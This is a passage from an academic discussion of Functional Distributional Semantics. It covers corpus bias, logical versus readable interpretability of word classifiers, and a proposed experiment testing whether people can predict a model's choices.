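Text also leaves out most of what speakers would judge to be true. Copestake and Herbelot described an "ideal distribution", which would record every expression that is true of each thing in a situation. Wikipedia is far from this ideal because its writers have little reason to mention, for example, that a particular dog has a liver. A model has to infer such facts from sentences about other things.

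Writers' choices about what to mention can also reflect prejudice. Lo and colleagues warn that their model has probably absorbed social biases from its corpus. For example, if the corpus describes mostly male surgeons, *surgeon* might get a lower truth value for a pixie that fits a woman than for one that fits a man. That value would look like a judgement about the woman, although it came from how often people wrote about male surgeons.

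The classifier form is useful for finding the bias, however. We can infer pixies from "a woman operates on a patient" and "a man operates on a patient", apply *surgeon* to the person in each, and compare the results. With word vectors, we could compare the cosine of *surgeon* and *woman* with that of *surgeon* and *man*, but a difference might show only that texts mention male surgeons more often. In the classifier test, both people are already operating on a patient, so a large difference is harder to justify.

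### Readable structure and readable content

Advocates of Functional Distributional Semantics claim that it has a logical interpretation, not that people can read its features. Emerson presents the framework as interpretable in terms of model theory, the branch of logic that defines truth relative to a set of individuals. In *Semantic Composition via Probabilistic Model Theory*, Emerson and Copestake describe the framework as learning a probabilistic version of such a set, with natural operations for inference and context. Emerson later connected the framework with a probabilistic first-order logic, which allows quantifiers such as *every*. Liu and Emerson say that many language tasks don't need logic, but that a logical interpretation is a clear advantage for research on semantics.

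These are claims about structure. We know which part of the model represents a thing, which part represents a word, and what it means to apply the word to the thing. In logic, too, we can tell that "every F is G" and "every G is H" imply "every F is H" without knowing what the letters stand for. Emerson and Copestake prove the counterpart for their model, that if the probability of G given F is 1 and the probability of H given G is 1, then the probability of H given F is also 1.

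The proof requires probabilities of exactly 1, which a trained model never produces. Emerson and Copestake say that a value such as 0.999 is still informative, because it means that one word almost always implies the other. But chaining such implications can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose that one bird in 200 is a penguin, and that penguins are the only birds that don't fly. The probability of *bird* given *penguin* is 1, and the probability of *flies* given *bird* is 0.995, but the probability of *flies* given *penguin* is 0. To be safe, we have to calculate the last probability directly, and the structure provides a way to do that.

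Readable content is what the *apple* classifier had before we removed its labels. It comes from the features, and a vector can have it without any logical structure, as the count vector for *cherry* does. The table separates what we can learn from each kind of inspection:

| Inspection | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights on named features | Which properties count towards the word | Whether the features measure what their names suggest |
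| Reading weights on latent features | Which words depend on the same units | What any unit stands for |
| Comparing two classifiers over all pixies | Whether the model treats one word as more general | Whether speakers would agree |
| Applying a classifier to a measured object | The model's answer for that object | The reason for the answer |
| Applying a classifier to a pixie inferred from a sentence | The model's answer given that sentence | Whether the encoder inferred a suitable pixie |
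| Comparing word vectors by cosine | Whether the words occur in similar contexts | How their meanings are related |
| Training a probe on word vectors | Whether information about a property is recoverable | Whether the model uses that information |

The objection about scale therefore weakens the advocates' main claim, but the objection about names does not. If a researcher can move a truth value from 0.18 to 1 by changing a setting, the value's logical role is clear but its size is arbitrary. Shortcuts and biases fall between these two objections, because the classifier's structure makes them easier to test for, but a researcher can see them without a test only by inspecting its content.

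### Can people predict what the model will do?

The papers on Functional Distributional Semantics argue that the model is interpretable because of how it is defined, and they support the model with test scores. A more direct test of interpretability would show people a representation and ask them to predict the model's behaviour. The word intrusion test only checks whether people can see what a dimension's top words have in common.

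Research on other models suggests that seeing a model's weights can help people with one task and hinder them in another, even when its features are named and its formula is short. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed people simple models that predicted apartment prices from named features. People who could see the weights of a model with only two features were better at predicting its output. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing when a model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

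A fair comparison of classifiers and vectors would have to separate structure from content. One way is to start with two representations that both have labels, such as count vectors and classifiers over listed properties, and hide the labels from half the participants:

| | Labels shown | Labels hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | *cherry*: pie 442, data 8 | *cherry*: 442, 8 |
| Word classifiers | *apple*: round 4, edible 6 | *apple*: 4, 6 |

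All four groups would learn how their model calculates its answers and see the same quantity of numbers. They would then predict their model's behaviour on a task both models can do, such as choosing which of two nouns better fits a description. A fifth group would see no representation.

If a model is right on 80 of 100 questions, a participant who ignores the representation and gives the right answers will correctly predict 80 of its choices. Half the questions should therefore be ones the model gets wrong, so that this strategy predicts only half of its choices. Some participants should also receive another word's weights under the label *apple*, for the same reason that researchers use control tasks with probes. If they predict the model's choices as well as participants who see the real weights for *apple*, the real weights didn't help.

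In a second task, participants should look for a mistake nobody has shown them, such as the orange that counts as an apple. If labels helped equally with vectors and classifiers, the benefit would come from readable content. If participants still did better with classifiers than with vectors when the labels were hidden, logical structure would be helping them predict a model's answers as well as state what it tests for.
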